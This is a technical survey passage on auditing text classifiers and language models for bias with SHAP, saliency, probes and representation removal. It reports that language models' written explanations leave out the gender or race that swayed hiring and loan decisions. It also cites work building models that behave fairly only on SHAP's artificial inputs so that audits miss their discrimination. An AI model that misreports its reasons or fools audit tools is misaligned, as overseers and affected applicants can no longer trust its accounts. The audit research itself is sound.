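Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between interventional and observational scores depends on the purpose. They trained a model to predict which borrowers would default, then set each applicant's highest-ranked features to their average values. This reduced the predicted risk far more when they followed the interventional ranking than the observational one. They also simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and the observational ranking recovered more of the 40. Interventional scores suit an applicant who wants to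 know what would change this model's output, while observational scores suit a biologist who wants to learn about the genes, regardless of which of several correlated ones the model used.

For an audit, the interventional version is better suited to testing whether the model used gender, because a word that the model ignores always gets a score of 0. The observational version is closer to testing whether the output contains information about gender, because it gives credit to any word that helps predict the output. Chen and colleagues show that even a feature the model never receives can get observational credit. They left body mass index out of a model that predicted deaths, and it still got credit because it was correlated with waist size and other inputs. They suggest using observational scores to detect implicit dependence on a sensitive attribute that a developer has excluded, though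 they note that simpler correlation checks can also do this.

Neither score is a complete answer to its question. An auditor who wants to know how often someone could correctly guess gender from the output would have to measure that separately, because an observational score doesn't measure it. Observational scores are also hard to estimate for text. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) warns that they are highly sensitive to sparse data, and texts are extremely sparse. For example, a misspelling that appears in only one CV identifies that CV, so an estimate based on the raw data would give the misspelling credit for the decision.

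Auditors also often use the interventional version without choosing it. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of TreeSHAP, a widely used program for models built from decision trees, use it by default. An auditor who reports "SHAP scores" should therefore check which version the software calculated.

Correlated features cause a problem even after this choice. If two features carry the same information, one training run may produce a model that relies mostly on the first, and another may produce an equally accurate model that relies mostly on the second. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) give a computer-checked proof that no ranking can then be faithful to each model, stay the same across training runs and put every feature in order. They conclude that SHAP-based audits for proxy discrimination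 are unreliable when features are strongly correlated. This matters for claims about a training method or a dataset. But an employer uses one particular screener, and if retraining changes what the model relies on, a faithful ranking should change too. Averaging over many retrained models, as they propose, gives a stable answer about the typical model rather than the one the employer uses.

Another solution is to score correlated features as a group. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single features can fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and that scores for groups can succeed. An auditor could treat all the gendered words in a CV as one unit. For the screener that rejects CVs with either "she" or "maternity", the pair would then get a score of 1, and the auditor would not have to divide the credit between the two words.

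### A score of zero when the model uses gender

Interventional Shapley values give an unused word a score of 0, but a score of 0 doesn't show that the model ignored the word. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that even exact Shapley values can be 0 for a feature relevant to a prediction and nonzero for an irrelevant one.

Suppose a screener gives these points:

| | Women | Men |
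|---|---|---|
| Part-time job | 2 | 1 |
| Full-time job | 0 | 3 |

Half the applicants for each kind of job are women, so gender and working hours are uncorrelated and both versions of SHAP agree. A woman who applies for a part-time job gets a score of 2. The average score is 1.5 for all applicants and 1 for women, so gender contributes −0.5 if it comes first. The average for part-time jobs is 1.5, so gender contributes +0.5 if it comes second. Her SHAP score for gender is the average of these two contributions, which is 0. But a man who applied for the part-time job would get one point less than she does, and a woman who applied for a full-time job would get three points less than a man.

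Averaging absolute scores over many applicants would reveal that this screener uses gender, since gender scores −1 for women who apply for full-time jobs and +1 for men who do. But Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, show that averaging isn't always enough. They built a model with two features whose values in the data all lie on a ring. The output clearly depends on the first feature, but that feature's interventional SHAP score is 0 at every point on the ring. This is because SHAP also evaluates the model at points off the ring, and they chose the model's outputs there so that the contributions to the score cancel out.

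A developer could do something similar on purpose. Kumar and colleagues cite work by Slack and others, who made models that discriminate on real inputs but behave differently on the artificial inputs that SHAP creates, so that the explanations make the models look fair.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found a fix. They prove that if a feature's SHAP score is 0 for every combination of feature values, including combinations that never occur together, then the model does not need that feature. If the average score over these combinations is small, removing the feature has only a small effect. To apply this result, one shuffles each column of the data table separately before calculating the scores. The guarantee also holds for Kernel SHAP, the usual method for approximating SHAP scores, even when the approximation is inaccurate.

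For a classifier that uses only which words appear, shuffling would mean mixing the words of different CVs. A low average score for "she" on the mixed CVs would be much stronger evidence than a low score on real ones that the model does not rely on the word. A high score would be harder to interpret, because the model might use "she" only in combinations that no applicant would write. Shuffling is less natural for models that process words in order, and swapping the pronouns in real CVs would be easier.

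### A score of zero when women do worse

Even when a score of zero correctly shows that a model ignores gender, the model's results can still differ by gender. Suppose a screener's only rule is to subtract 1 point for a career gap, and 40% of the women and 10% of the men who apply have one. Women then lose 0.4 points on average and men lose 0.1, a difference of 0.3. Yet the interventional score for gender is 0 for every applicant, and swapping "she" and "he" doesn't change how many points anyone loses.

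Observational scores do reflect the difference. If half the applicants are women, the average deduction is 0.25. Learning that an applicant is a woman raises the expected deduction to 0.4, which lowers the expected output by 0.15. Once the career gap is known, learning the applicant's gender changes nothing. The observational score for gender averages these two effects, giving −0.075 for every woman and +0.075 for every man. The scores therefore show that the output is related to gender, but they differ by only 0.15, half of the actual difference, because the method attributes the rest to the career gap.

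The interventional scores for the career gap contain the full 0.3 difference between the average predictions for men and women. An applicant with a gap gets −0.75 and one without gets +0.25, since both are measured against the average deduction of 0.25. The average score is −0.15 for women and +0.15 for men. Because the reference value is the same for everyone, completeness ensures that any difference between the groups' average predictions appears in the scores. An auditor could use this to trace a known disparity to the features that produce it, but would have to score every feature, not just those on a list of gendered words, and would need to know which applicants are women. Anyone who knows which applicants are women can find the disparity by comparing average predictions, without saliency scores.

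## Comparisons of saliency with measured bias

Mathematical results show how saliency scores can go wrong, but not how often they do in trained classifiers. To investigate this, Wang and colleagues measured the bias in thousands of predictions by swapping identity terms, calculated saliency scores for the same predictions, and checked whether the two were correlated.

They chose comments that mentioned race (Black or white people), gender (women or men) or religion (Christians, Muslims or Jews) from Civil Comments and Jigsaw, two collections of online comments labelled as toxic or not. They trained two text encoders, BERT and RoBERTa, to recognise toxic comments, and asked three small generative models, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, whether each comment was toxic. They explained the predictions with 16 variants of saliency methods, some of which differed only in how they turned a token's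 list of numbers into a single score.

### Individual unfairness and fairness correlation

*Individual unfairness* (IU) is how much a prediction changes when another group's identity terms replace those in the text:

IU(x) = | f(x) − mean of f(x′) |

Here f is the probability of the class that the classifier chose for the original comment x, and the mean is over the versions x′ that mention the other groups. Suppose a classifier gives a comment about Muslims a 0.80 probability of being toxic. If the probability is 0.60 when the comment mentions Christians instead and 0.70 when it mentions Jews, the mean is 0.65 and the individual unfairness is 0.15. With three groups, averaging can hide bias. If the other two versions had probabilities of 0.70 and 0.90, the individual unfairness would be 0, although each swap changes the probability by 0.10.

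*Fairness correlation* is the correlation, over comments, between individual unfairness and sensitive token reliance, the identity-term score furthest from zero. Wang and colleagues calculate the correlation r separately for each combination of group and predicted class, such as comments about Black people that the classifier called toxic, and then average:

fairness correlation = mean of | r(reliance, IU) | over all combinations

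Dropping the sign of r allows for identity terms that push against the predicted class, whose scores become more negative as reliance grows.

For example, suppose four comments have individual unfairness of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and reliance scores of 0.2, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.3. Then r is 0.6. The two more biased predictions have higher reliance scores than the two less biased ones, but the order within each pair is reversed.

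### Results for single predictions

The table shows results for race on Civil Comments. It also gives comprehensiveness, the faithfulness measure based on removing the highest-scoring words. DecompX traces each token's contribution through the layers of an encoder.

| Method | BERT: fairness correlation | BERT: comprehensiveness | Qwen3-4B: fairness correlation | Qwen3-4B: comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
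| Occlusion, absolute values | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 22.48 |
| Occlusion | 0.62 | 13.16 | 0.27 | 20.05 |
| Attention | 0.62 | 4.50 | 0.14 | 10.34 |
| Integrated gradients, L2 norm | 0.57 | 4.81 | 0.25 | 12.33 |
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.50 | 4.82 | 0.32 | 12.30 |
| Integrated gradients, mean | 0.45 | 10.68 | 0.04 | 14.21 |
| DecompX | 0.40 | 16.08 | – | – |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.21 | 5.99 | 0.02 | 11.49 |
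| Gradient, mean | 0.06 | 0.77 | 0.06 | 11.41 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that saliency can identify biased predictions if the auditor picks the right method. Occlusion did best on BERT and the L2 norms on Qwen3-4B. Averaging the entries of the gradient did badly on both, which they attribute to the difficulty of getting the direction of each token's effect right. The pattern was similar on Jigsaw and in a test where language models judged the sentiment of 1,000 tweets about women and men.

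Kernel SHAP's low scores matter because auditors use SHAP so often, but they may be low because the method was run on too few altered copies of each comment. On Qwen3-4B, it took about a third as long per comment as occlusion, which runs the model only about once per token. Kernel SHAP therefore probably used fewer copies than the comment had tokens, which is too few for a stable fit. LIME, which works similarly, also needed many copies to find planted words reliably.

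Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variance in one quantity that the other accounts for. On BERT, the best saliency method accounts for about 44% of the variance in individual unfairness. On Qwen3-4B, the best correlation is 0.32, or about a tenth of the variance, so a high saliency score on that model is a weak indicator of how biased a particular prediction is.

Such scores can still help an auditor with limited time choose which predictions to check. Wang and colleagues split Qwen3-4B's 4,000 predictions on comments about race into two halves by the L2 norm of the gradient. Individual unfairness averaged 5.02 percentage points in the upper half and 0.09 in the lower half, so the upper half contained 98% of the total unfairness.

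Part of this success may have nothing to do with identity terms. When a classifier is almost certain, individual words barely affect its predicted probability, so individual unfairness and probability-based gradients are both close to zero. The saliency of "table" might then rank predictions by unfairness nearly as well as the saliency of "black". Raw scores worked better than scores divided by the total for the text, which fits this explanation because dividing by the total removes the effect of confidence. An auditor could test how well the classifier's confidence alone predicts individual unfairness.

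### How much of the agreement is built in

Occlusion has an advantage in this comparison because it alters the same words as the swap that defines individual unfairness. Take a comment with one identity term, "black", which has an occlusion score s. If "white" replaces it, the new word has an occlusion score s′ of its own. Removing either word leaves the same text, so the two scores differ by exactly as much as the two predictions:

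IU = | f(x) − f(x′) | = | s − s′ |

If "black" adds 0.3 to the probability and "white" would add 0.1 in the same place, the individual unfairness is 0.2. These two contributions are the words' occlusion scores, s and s′, so testing occlusion against individual unfairness compares s with s − s′. Even if s and s′ were independent and had equal variance, s would have a correlation of 0.71 with s − s′. The correlation between the absolute values of s and s − s′ would be 0.46 if the scores were also normally distributed around zero.

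By this rough measure, the 0.66 on BERT is more than the overlap alone would produce, while the 0.26 on Qwen3-4B is less. The Qwen3-4B value may be low because the model reacts to any mention of race. In that case, the swap would leave s and s′ nearly equal, but occlusion would still give "black" a high score.

Attention doesn't have this advantage, because calculating it changes no words, but it still reached 0.62 on BERT. This is better evidence that saliency tracks bias on BERT than the occlusion result is. On Qwen3-4B, however, attention reached only 0.14.

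Saliency and individual unfairness also depend on the same word list, so both can miss a classifier's reaction to words outside it. If a toxicity classifier reacted to dialect forms such as "yup" and "goin", as Liu and colleagues' sentiment classifier did, both measures could still be zero for a comment that contains these words. The fairness correlation would count this as agreement.

Word lists can miss other proxies too. Few lists of racial identity terms would include "Morehouse", the name of a historically Black college. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) added membership of a college's alumni network to anonymised CVs. The language models they tested favoured candidates from Morehouse and Howard University, which is also historically Black, over those from Georgetown and Emory. A college's name can signal more than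 race, but the preference shrank when the researchers neutralised the part of the models' internal representation that distinguished Black from white people in other texts.

Wang and colleagues recalculated the saliency of gender using only "he", "his", "him", "she" and "her", while still measuring individual unfairness with the full list of 222 words per gender. The fairness correlations hardly changed, so an incomplete list of identity terms may be enough to flag biased predictions. But every word on the full list is gendered, so the result doesn't extend to indirect cues such as hobbies, colleges or dialect.

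An auditor with a word list and sensible replacements can measure individual unfairness directly, so saliency would be more useful for words with no obvious counterpart, such as "headscarf". Wang and colleagues' test can't show how well saliency works for those words, because measuring individual unfairness requires a replacement.

### Choosing the fairest model

A developer might compare the saliency of identity terms across several models and choose the one with the lowest average. Wang and colleagues tested this on seven versions of each encoder, one trained normally and six trained with methods meant to reduce bias, and on four prompts for each language model. They used a validation set of 200 or 500 comments to rank the candidates by average absolute reliance on identity terms, then compared this ranking with individual unfairness on the test set.

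No saliency method consistently did as well as simply measuring individual unfairness on the validation set. That measurement ranked the four prompts perfectly for the language models. Some saliency methods sometimes did well, such as the L2 norm of the gradient for race and religion on BERT, but a developer would not know in advance which method to trust. Most of the methods also require more computation than the swap.

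Reliance scores can rank predictions correctly within each model and still rank the models wrongly. Suppose the reliance score is always four times the individual unfairness in model A and equal to it in model B. The two measures are then perfectly correlated within each model. If average individual unfairness is 0.05 in A and 0.08 in B, average reliance is 0.20 in A and 0.08 in B, so a developer who chooses the model with lower reliance will pick B, the less fair one. Wang and colleagues suspect a similar problem, because training or prompting a model to be less biased can also change how its saliency scores behave.

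### Group disparities

The researchers also tested whether saliency could predict which models had the largest disparities between groups. They used the difference in average reliance between groups to predict the differences in accuracy, false positives, and false negatives. The resulting rankings of models were no better than chance.

Disparities measured on the validation set did no better than saliency, which weakens this result as evidence against saliency. On race, the accuracy gaps of the seven BERT models ranged from 0 to 3.1 percentage points. With accuracy around 78%, even 500 comments per group would leave a standard error of about 2.6 points on each gap, so the validation sets were probably too small for any method to rank the models.

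One reason to expect saliency to miss group disparities is that reducing individual unfairness can leave them in place or even increase them. One of the six methods trained BERT on extra copies of the comments with the identity terms swapped. Average individual unfairness for race fell from 3.17 to 0.50 points, but the gap in false negative rates grew from 10.0 to 18.5 points. A saliency method that tracked individual unfairness perfectly would have shown a large improvement for this model.

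Biased decisions can also cancel out across people. In *Does Thinking Help Fairness?*, Pan, Daly and colleagues (2026) turned census, criminal and credit records into short descriptions and asked three language models to make predictions about each person. They then changed only the person's sex or race. They also compared the answers the models gave directly with those they gave after written reasoning.

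Among 4,999 people, reasoning in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B created 646 new cases in which changing the person's sex changed the predicted income bracket. Only the male version got the higher bracket in 337 of them, and only the female version did in 309. The difference is 0.56% of the people, so an audit of group averages would show almost no gap between the sexes. In QwQ-32B, reasoning created 351 new cases in which changing the person's race changed the prediction of reoffending. Of these, 269 disadvantaged the non-white version and 82 the white version, which produced a visible gap between the group averages.

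### Faithfulness and fairness

Wang and colleagues found no clear link between faithfulness and fairness correlation, and they advise auditors against choosing a saliency method by its faithfulness scores, even though these don't require a word list. DecompX had the highest comprehensiveness on BERT but only a middling fairness correlation, while occlusion with absolute values had nearly the lowest comprehensiveness and the highest fairness correlation.

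The occlusion result is easy to explain, because taking absolute values moves words that count against the prediction to the top of the ranking. Masking those words strengthens the prediction, which lowers comprehensiveness. But an auditor looking for bias wants to know about an identity term whether it counts for or against the prediction. Wang and colleagues mention two more general reasons: faithfulness tests cover all the words in a text, not just the identity terms, and they mask words instead of replacing them.

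Across the 15 methods tested on each model, the correlation between comprehensiveness, a measure of faithfulness, and fairness correlation is about 0.19 for BERT and 0.47 for Qwen3-4B. With so few methods, neither figure is clearly different from zero, but the Qwen3-4B result is compatible with a moderate relationship. Faithfulness therefore seems too unreliable to guide the choice of method, but the data don't show that it is irrelevant.

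*On the Interplay between Fairness and Explainability* (Brandl, Bugliarello and Chalkidis, 2023) compares whole models to test whether fairer ones have better explanations. The data were 10,000 biographies of people in five medical occupations and 4,500 cases from the European Court of Human Rights, for which the model predicts which article a state violated. The study compared an ordinary RoBERTa classifier with versions trained by five methods for improving fairness and three for improving explanations. Models trained by the last three methods select part of the text and then classify using only that part.

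They measured fairness as the gap in F1 between women and men, or between cases against Eastern European states and other cases. One of their measures of explanation quality was agreement with human judgement:

agreement = (words marked by people among the model's top k) / k

where k is the number of words that people marked. For the court cases, they used paragraphs instead of words, and an automatic procedure supplied the reference answers.

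| Model | Biographies: gap | Biographies: agreement | Court cases: gap | Court cases: agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2.0 | 52.0% | 0.2 | 48.8% |
| Penalty on overconfidence, for fairness | 1.0 | 49.4% | 2.9 | 49.9% |
| Equalised group sizes, for fairness | 3.7 | 47.8% | 2.5 | 50.5% |
| Basic text selection, for explanations | 1.7 | 45.7% | 0.6 | 57.1% |

Brandl and colleagues conclude that fairness and explanation quality are independent. The correlation between gap and agreement is about −0.05 across the nine models for the biographies and −0.08 across the eight for the court cases. Both are close to zero, but eight or nine models are too few to rule out a fairly strong relationship.

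The finding does not necessarily contradict Wang and colleagues' success with single predictions, because the two studies measured different things. Agreement with the words people mark doesn't show whether a model relies on gender. Suppose people mark four words in a nurse's biography, and the model's top four include three of them. The agreement is 75% whether the model's fourth word is "she" or "also". Brandl and colleagues also compared models with each other and looked at gaps between groups, and Wang and colleagues found saliency unreliable for both of these too.

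Brandl and colleagues' own data include a case where saliency did reveal bias. They trained models on biographies in which every nurse and psychologist was a woman and every surgeon, dentist and physician was a man. The ordinary model then recognised no male nurses. In its saliency scores, "she", "her" and "Mrs" counted strongly in favour of "nurse", and "he" counted against it. Replacing pronouns, titles and names with neutral ones raised the F1 for male nurses from 0 to 61.5. Saliency can therefore expose a bias this extreme, although the bias would also be obvious from the error rates.

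### Models' written explanations

Researchers can also ask a language model directly whether bias affected its answer. Wang and colleagues did this for Qwen3-4B's 4,000 predictions about comments that mention race. They asked the model whether stereotypes or biases had influenced its answer and, separately, which five words had influenced it most. For the second question, they flagged a prediction if the five words included an identity term. They also asked GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model, the same questions about Qwen3-4B's predictions.

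| Way of flagging predictions | Number flagged | Average individual unfairness: flagged | Average individual unfairness: not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, question about bias | 86 | 0.07 | 2.59 |
| Qwen3-4B, five words | 2,063 | 3.55 | 1.49 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, question about bias | 399 | 4.42 | 2.35 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, five words | 2,153 | 3.33 | 1.65 |
| Gradient, L2 norm, upper half | 2,000 | 5.02 | 0.09 |

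When asked whether its own predictions were biased, Qwen3-4B flagged ones that were less biased than the rest. GPT-OSS-120B did better, but the 399 predictions it flagged were less biased on average than the 2,000 with the highest saliency. A stronger model might narrow this gap. Asking for influential words worked better than asking Qwen3-4B about bias, perhaps because that question doesn't prompt the model to defend its predictions.

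Studies of larger models have mostly looked at the explanations that models generate for their answers. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which GPT-3.5 compares a man and a woman applying for a nursing job. It chose the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped only the candidates' genders, it chose the candidate who was now a woman 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, traits and skills, but never gender.

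To test this more generally, the researchers used 30 ambiguous questions that invite stereotypes. For each concept in a question, such as a person's wealth or what the person was doing, they measured how much changing or removing it shifted the model's answers. They also counted how often the explanations cited the concept. Their faithfulness score is the correlation between these two quantities:

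faithfulness = r(effect on the answers, share of explanations that cite the concept)

GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56, but the uncertainty was large because there were only 30 questions. Despite GPT-3.5's top score, both it and GPT-4o consistently made the omission that matters most to an auditor: they left social identity out of their explanations, however much it affected their answers.

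When an explanation omits an influential attribute, the omission is not always a sign of prejudice. Matton and colleagues gave GPT-4o a question about a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale, which asked who was incompetent. GPT-4o nearly always answered that the question was ambiguous. When the researchers removed the information about wealth, it often chose the man who had asked for help. Wealth therefore had a large effect, probably because it triggered the model's caution about stereotypes. The explanations mentioned neither the wealth nor the caution.

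When Karvonen and Marks added realistic details, such as a company description, to a hiring task, interview rates favoured Black and female candidates by up to 12 percentage points. They found no mention of race or gender in the models' reasoning, including Claude 4 Sonnet's reasoning on 63 CVs for which changing the candidate's apparent race or gender had reversed the decision.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin et al., 2026) automated this kind of search for hiring, loans and university admissions. One language model proposes attributes that might matter, and the system writes versions of each application with and without them. The system reports an attribute if it significantly shifts the tested model's decisions and that model cites it in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed. In hiring, the system reported gender effects in five of seven models, all in favour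 of women. In loan decisions, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where it changed the decision.

Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related attribute in 67.5% of its answers, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. But a model can mention an attribute and deny that it affected the decision. In loan decisions, Grok described demographic details as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". The system counts such a denial as citing the attribute, so it would not report an effect that a model routinely denied. Arcuschin and colleagues also point out that an unmentioned factor may be legitimate, and that the altered applications sometimes differ in more than the intended attribute.

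Written reasoning contains some information about bias. Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, measured 11 kinds of bias in the reasoning and in the answers of five language models. The correlation between the two was below 0.6 in most cases, which suggests that unbiased reasoning is weak evidence of an unbiased answer. This figure should not be compared with the 0.66 for occlusion on BERT, because the researchers measured different things in different models.

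Reasoning also makes saliency harder to use. Wang and colleagues left out reasoning models because the saliency fell mostly on the reasoning steps instead of the comment. An identity term could shape the reasoning but still get a low saliency score for the final answer. Swapping the attribute and letting the model reason again avoids this problem. When Pan and colleagues did this, reasoning removed 620 of the cases in which the attribute decided the answer but created 3,508 new ones. In the new cases, the average difference in probability between the two versions of a person rose from 2 percentage points without reasoning to 84 with it.

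## Probing and removal experiments on attributes that no single word carries

A list of identity terms doesn't help an auditor when a writer's gender, age or dialect shows only in many small habits of wording. Suppose a CV contains 30 words that are each 1.2 times as common in women's CVs as in men's, and that occur independently of one another. If the odds that a woman wrote the CV start out even, one of these words raises them only to 6 to 5, but all 30 together raise them to 1.2³⁰, or about 237 to 1.

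Suppose a screener adds 0.03 to the rejection score for each of these words and 0.4 for "unemployed". The 30 words add 0.9 in total, more than twice as much as "unemployed", yet each ranks far below it in a saliency explanation. An auditor who looks for the largest score among the words on a list will probably find nothing, because these words aren't on the list. Adding up their scores would give the right total, but only if the auditor already knew which words to include. Swapping words is also difficult, because no single replacement turns one group's way of writing into another's.

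Weak cues do combine in practice. In a study by Tan and colleagues, a language model guessed gender from the activities, volunteering and hobbies listed in CVs. Because such cues may combine in the model's internal representation, researchers often look there. A probe tests whether the representation contains information about the attribute. A removal experiment takes that information out and tests whether the predictions change.

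### Classifiers that pick up who the author is

Liu and colleagues found that their sentiment classifier's errors depended on the writer's race, and that the errors of a second classifier depended on gender and age. They trained this second network to predict whether a tweet had mentioned another user, after all such mentions had been deleted. In the training data, 80% of the men's tweets had contained a mention, compared with 20% of the women's. On new tweets that had never contained a mention, the network wrongly predicted one for 24% of the men's and 12% of the women's. With a similar imbalance by age in the training data, the rates were 25% for writers under 35 and 10% for older ones. The network never received the writers' gender or age, so it must have used something in the text that correlates with them, possibly style, topic or an occasional revealing phrase such as "my husband".

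Liu and colleagues also used saliency without a word list. They trained one model for the task and another to predict the author's attribute, then compared how the two models' saliency was spread over the words of each tweet. The more unbalanced the training data, the more the two distributions overlapped and the more the task model's predictions differed between groups. They concluded that the task model had come to rely on the author's language style.

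The overlap could have another cause, however. In unbalanced data, a tweet's sentiment also predicts its author's race. If the race model was trained on the same unbalanced tweets, it would have learned to use emotional words, and the overlap would have grown even if the sentiment model ignored style. The differences in error rates are better evidence, since they don't depend on the race model.

### What a probe can recover

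Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested whether a text classifier encodes writers' attributes even when these are useless for the task. They trained networks on about 160,000 tweets to predict either sentiment or whether a mention had been deleted, with each group of writers equally common in each class. They then froze each network and trained a probe, which they call an attacker, to predict the writer's attribute from the network's representation of each tweet. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

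They also tried to remove the attribute with *adversarial training*. They trained an adversary to predict the attribute from the network's representation, while training the network both to do its task and to make the adversary fail. The table shows a probe's accuracy before and after adversarial training, and the accuracy of a network trained only to predict the attribute.

| Task | Attribute | Network trained for the attribute | Probe, ordinary training | Fresh probe, adversarial training |
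|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 83.9% | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mentions | Race | 83.9% | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mentions | Gender | 67.7% | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mentions | Age | 64.8% | 59.4% | 57.3% |

The attribute could still be partly recovered after adversarial training, even though the adversary's own accuracy was around 50% in every case. With sentiment as the task and race as the attribute, the adversary scored 49.0%, but a new probe with the same architecture and data reached 56.0%, and 59.7% on tweets not used in the adversarial training. One likely reason is that training penalizes the network only for information the current adversary can detect, so the network can keep the information by encoding it differently. Larger adversaries, more weight on the adversary and using up to five adversaries at once all helped in some cases, but none removed the attribute completely.

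The race results are an extreme case because other researchers had inferred the race labels from Twitter users' locations and the words in their tweets, so the labels are closely tied to language. The probes did only modestly better than guessing on the gender and age labels, which came from people's online profiles.

Elazar and Goldberg trained ten adversarial networks and looked for tweets whose author's race at least nine of the ten probes still predicted correctly. These included "Naw im cool" and "Going over Bae house" for black authors, and "Been doing Spanish homework for 2 hours" for white ones. None of these contains an identity term, and the last reveals its author's race through its topic as much as its style. Words in the consistently recognised tweets also tended to be rarer, so the adversary may have had too few chances to remove their influence.

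Elazar and Goldberg inferred that decisions by such classifiers probably depend on demographic attributes, but their probes don't establish this. In the balanced data, the author's race didn't help to predict the sentiment, so training would have done little to make the network use it. Testing whether the network uses race requires changing the representation.

### Removing a direction

Suppose a screener represents each CV by two numbers, and a linear probe reads gender from them by calculating 0.6 times the first number plus 0.8 times the second. A positive result means a woman and a negative one a man. The probe's weights define a direction, u = (0.6, 0.8), whose length is 1. To remove gender, one subtracts from each representation h the part that lies along this direction:

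h′ = h − (h · u) u

If a woman's CV is at (2, 1) and a man's is at (−0.4, −2.2), the probe gives 2 for the first and −2 for the second. Removing the probe's direction moves both to (0.8, −0.6), where the probe gives 0, so it can no longer distinguish them.

Whether removing the gender direction changes the decision depends on the screener's last step. If the score is just the first number, the woman's score falls from 2 to 0.8 and the man's rises from −0.4 to 0.8, so the screener was using the gender direction. If the score is instead 0.8 times the first number minus 0.6 times the second, both CVs score 1 before and after the removal, so the screener does not use gender even though it encodes it perfectly.

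Real representations have hundreds of dimensions, and gender can be spread over many of them. *Iterative nullspace projection*, introduced in *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020), therefore trains a linear probe, removes its direction, and repeats this on what is left until no linear probe beats guessing. Hand-picked word pairs miss much of what a model associates with gender, just as word lists do. After the researchers removed ten directions based on pairs such as "she" and "he" from word embeddings, a linear probe could still tell words with male associations from those with female ones 80.7% of the time, compared with 54.4% after they removed ten learned directions.

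Ravfogel and colleagues also applied the method, which removes internal directions, to the biographies from *Bias in Bios*. For a classifier that summed the embeddings of a biography's words, the correlation between an occupation's gender gap and its share of women fell from 0.90 to 0.43, and accuracy fell from 78% to 73%. Deleting names and pronouns from the text, as in the original study, had weakened the correlation less, leaving it at 0.71 for a similar classifier. For a classifier based on BERT, removing directions reduced the typical gap in true positive rates from 18 to 10 points and accuracy from 81% to 75%.

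These results show that the method can reduce disparity, but they are weaker evidence about what the original classifiers used. Ravfogel and colleagues retrained the last layer after the removal, and for BERT they used 300 probes, each of which removes a direction. Removing that many directions could also degrade other information that happens to differ between women and men.

### Encoded but not used

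*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tests whether a model uses a property by removing it and measuring how much performance drops, with two controls. The first removes the same number of random directions, to check whether any change of that size would hurt performance as much. The second gives the property back to the model as an extra input and retrains the final step. If performance recovers, the drop came mainly from losing the property rather than from something else that was removed with it.

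They tested grammatical properties in BERT, not sensitive attributes, but the logic is the same. The task was to predict each word from BERT's final representation of it. (The word itself was in the input, which is why accuracy starts so high.)

| Property | Probe | Guessing the commonest class | Word prediction, original | Property removed | Random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, detailed | 89.5% | 13.2% | 94.1% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
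| Part of speech, broad | 92.3% | 31.8% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5% | 86.1% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.0% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe could easily find where phrases began and ended, yet removing this information didn't hurt the model's performance. Across the six properties tested, the rank correlation between a probe's accuracy and the property's importance was 0.085. Six properties are too few to estimate a correlation well, but the phrase-boundary result alone shows that a probe can detect a property the model doesn't rely on.

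The result for the detailed parts of speech has held up less well. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment and needed 765 projections to remove this property from BERT's 768-dimensional representation. Word prediction accuracy fell to 14.6%, but it fell to 4.9% when they removed the same number of random directions. By the test's own rule, this is no evidence that BERT used the property.

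*Mean projection* gave a much clearer result. For each class, it removes the direction from the average of all the other classes to the average of that class. Removing only 45 directions this way reduced accuracy to 65.4%, compared with 93.9% after removing 45 random directions. LEACE, a method that provably removes everything a linear probe could use, gave similar results. For gender, *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that a single mean projection protects against linear probes about as well as 35 rounds of the iterative method and disturbs the rest of the representation less. An auditor testing whether a classifier uses an attribute should therefore start with mean projection or LEACE, which are more precise.

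### Hiring decisions by language models

In their work on CV screening, Karvonen and Marks removed race and gender from language models while they were making decisions. They first ran each model on invented scenarios that differed in the person's race or gender, and took the difference between the average representations as the direction. But setting the component along that direction to zero badly damaged some models. Suppose the component averages 5 for women and 3 for men. Zero is then a value the model hardly ever sees. Karvonen and Marks instead set it to the midpoint, here 4, for every applicant:

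h′ = h − (h · u − b) u

where b is the midpoint. They did this for race and gender at every token and in every layer.

Adding realistic company details had produced gaps in interview rates of up to 11 percentage points in the four open models they edited. The edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points, and usually below 1. General damage to the models is unlikely to explain this reduction, because average acceptance rates in settings without bias changed by at most 1.8 points. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by less than half a point for two models, and by 1.1 and 3.7 points for the other two.

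The edit also weakened the preference for candidates from Morehouse and Howard, although the directions came from scenarios that marked race with explicit signals such as names. This suggests that the models turn quite different cues into a shared internal signal. If so, a removal test can catch proxies that nobody has listed, which are hard to find with word-level scores.

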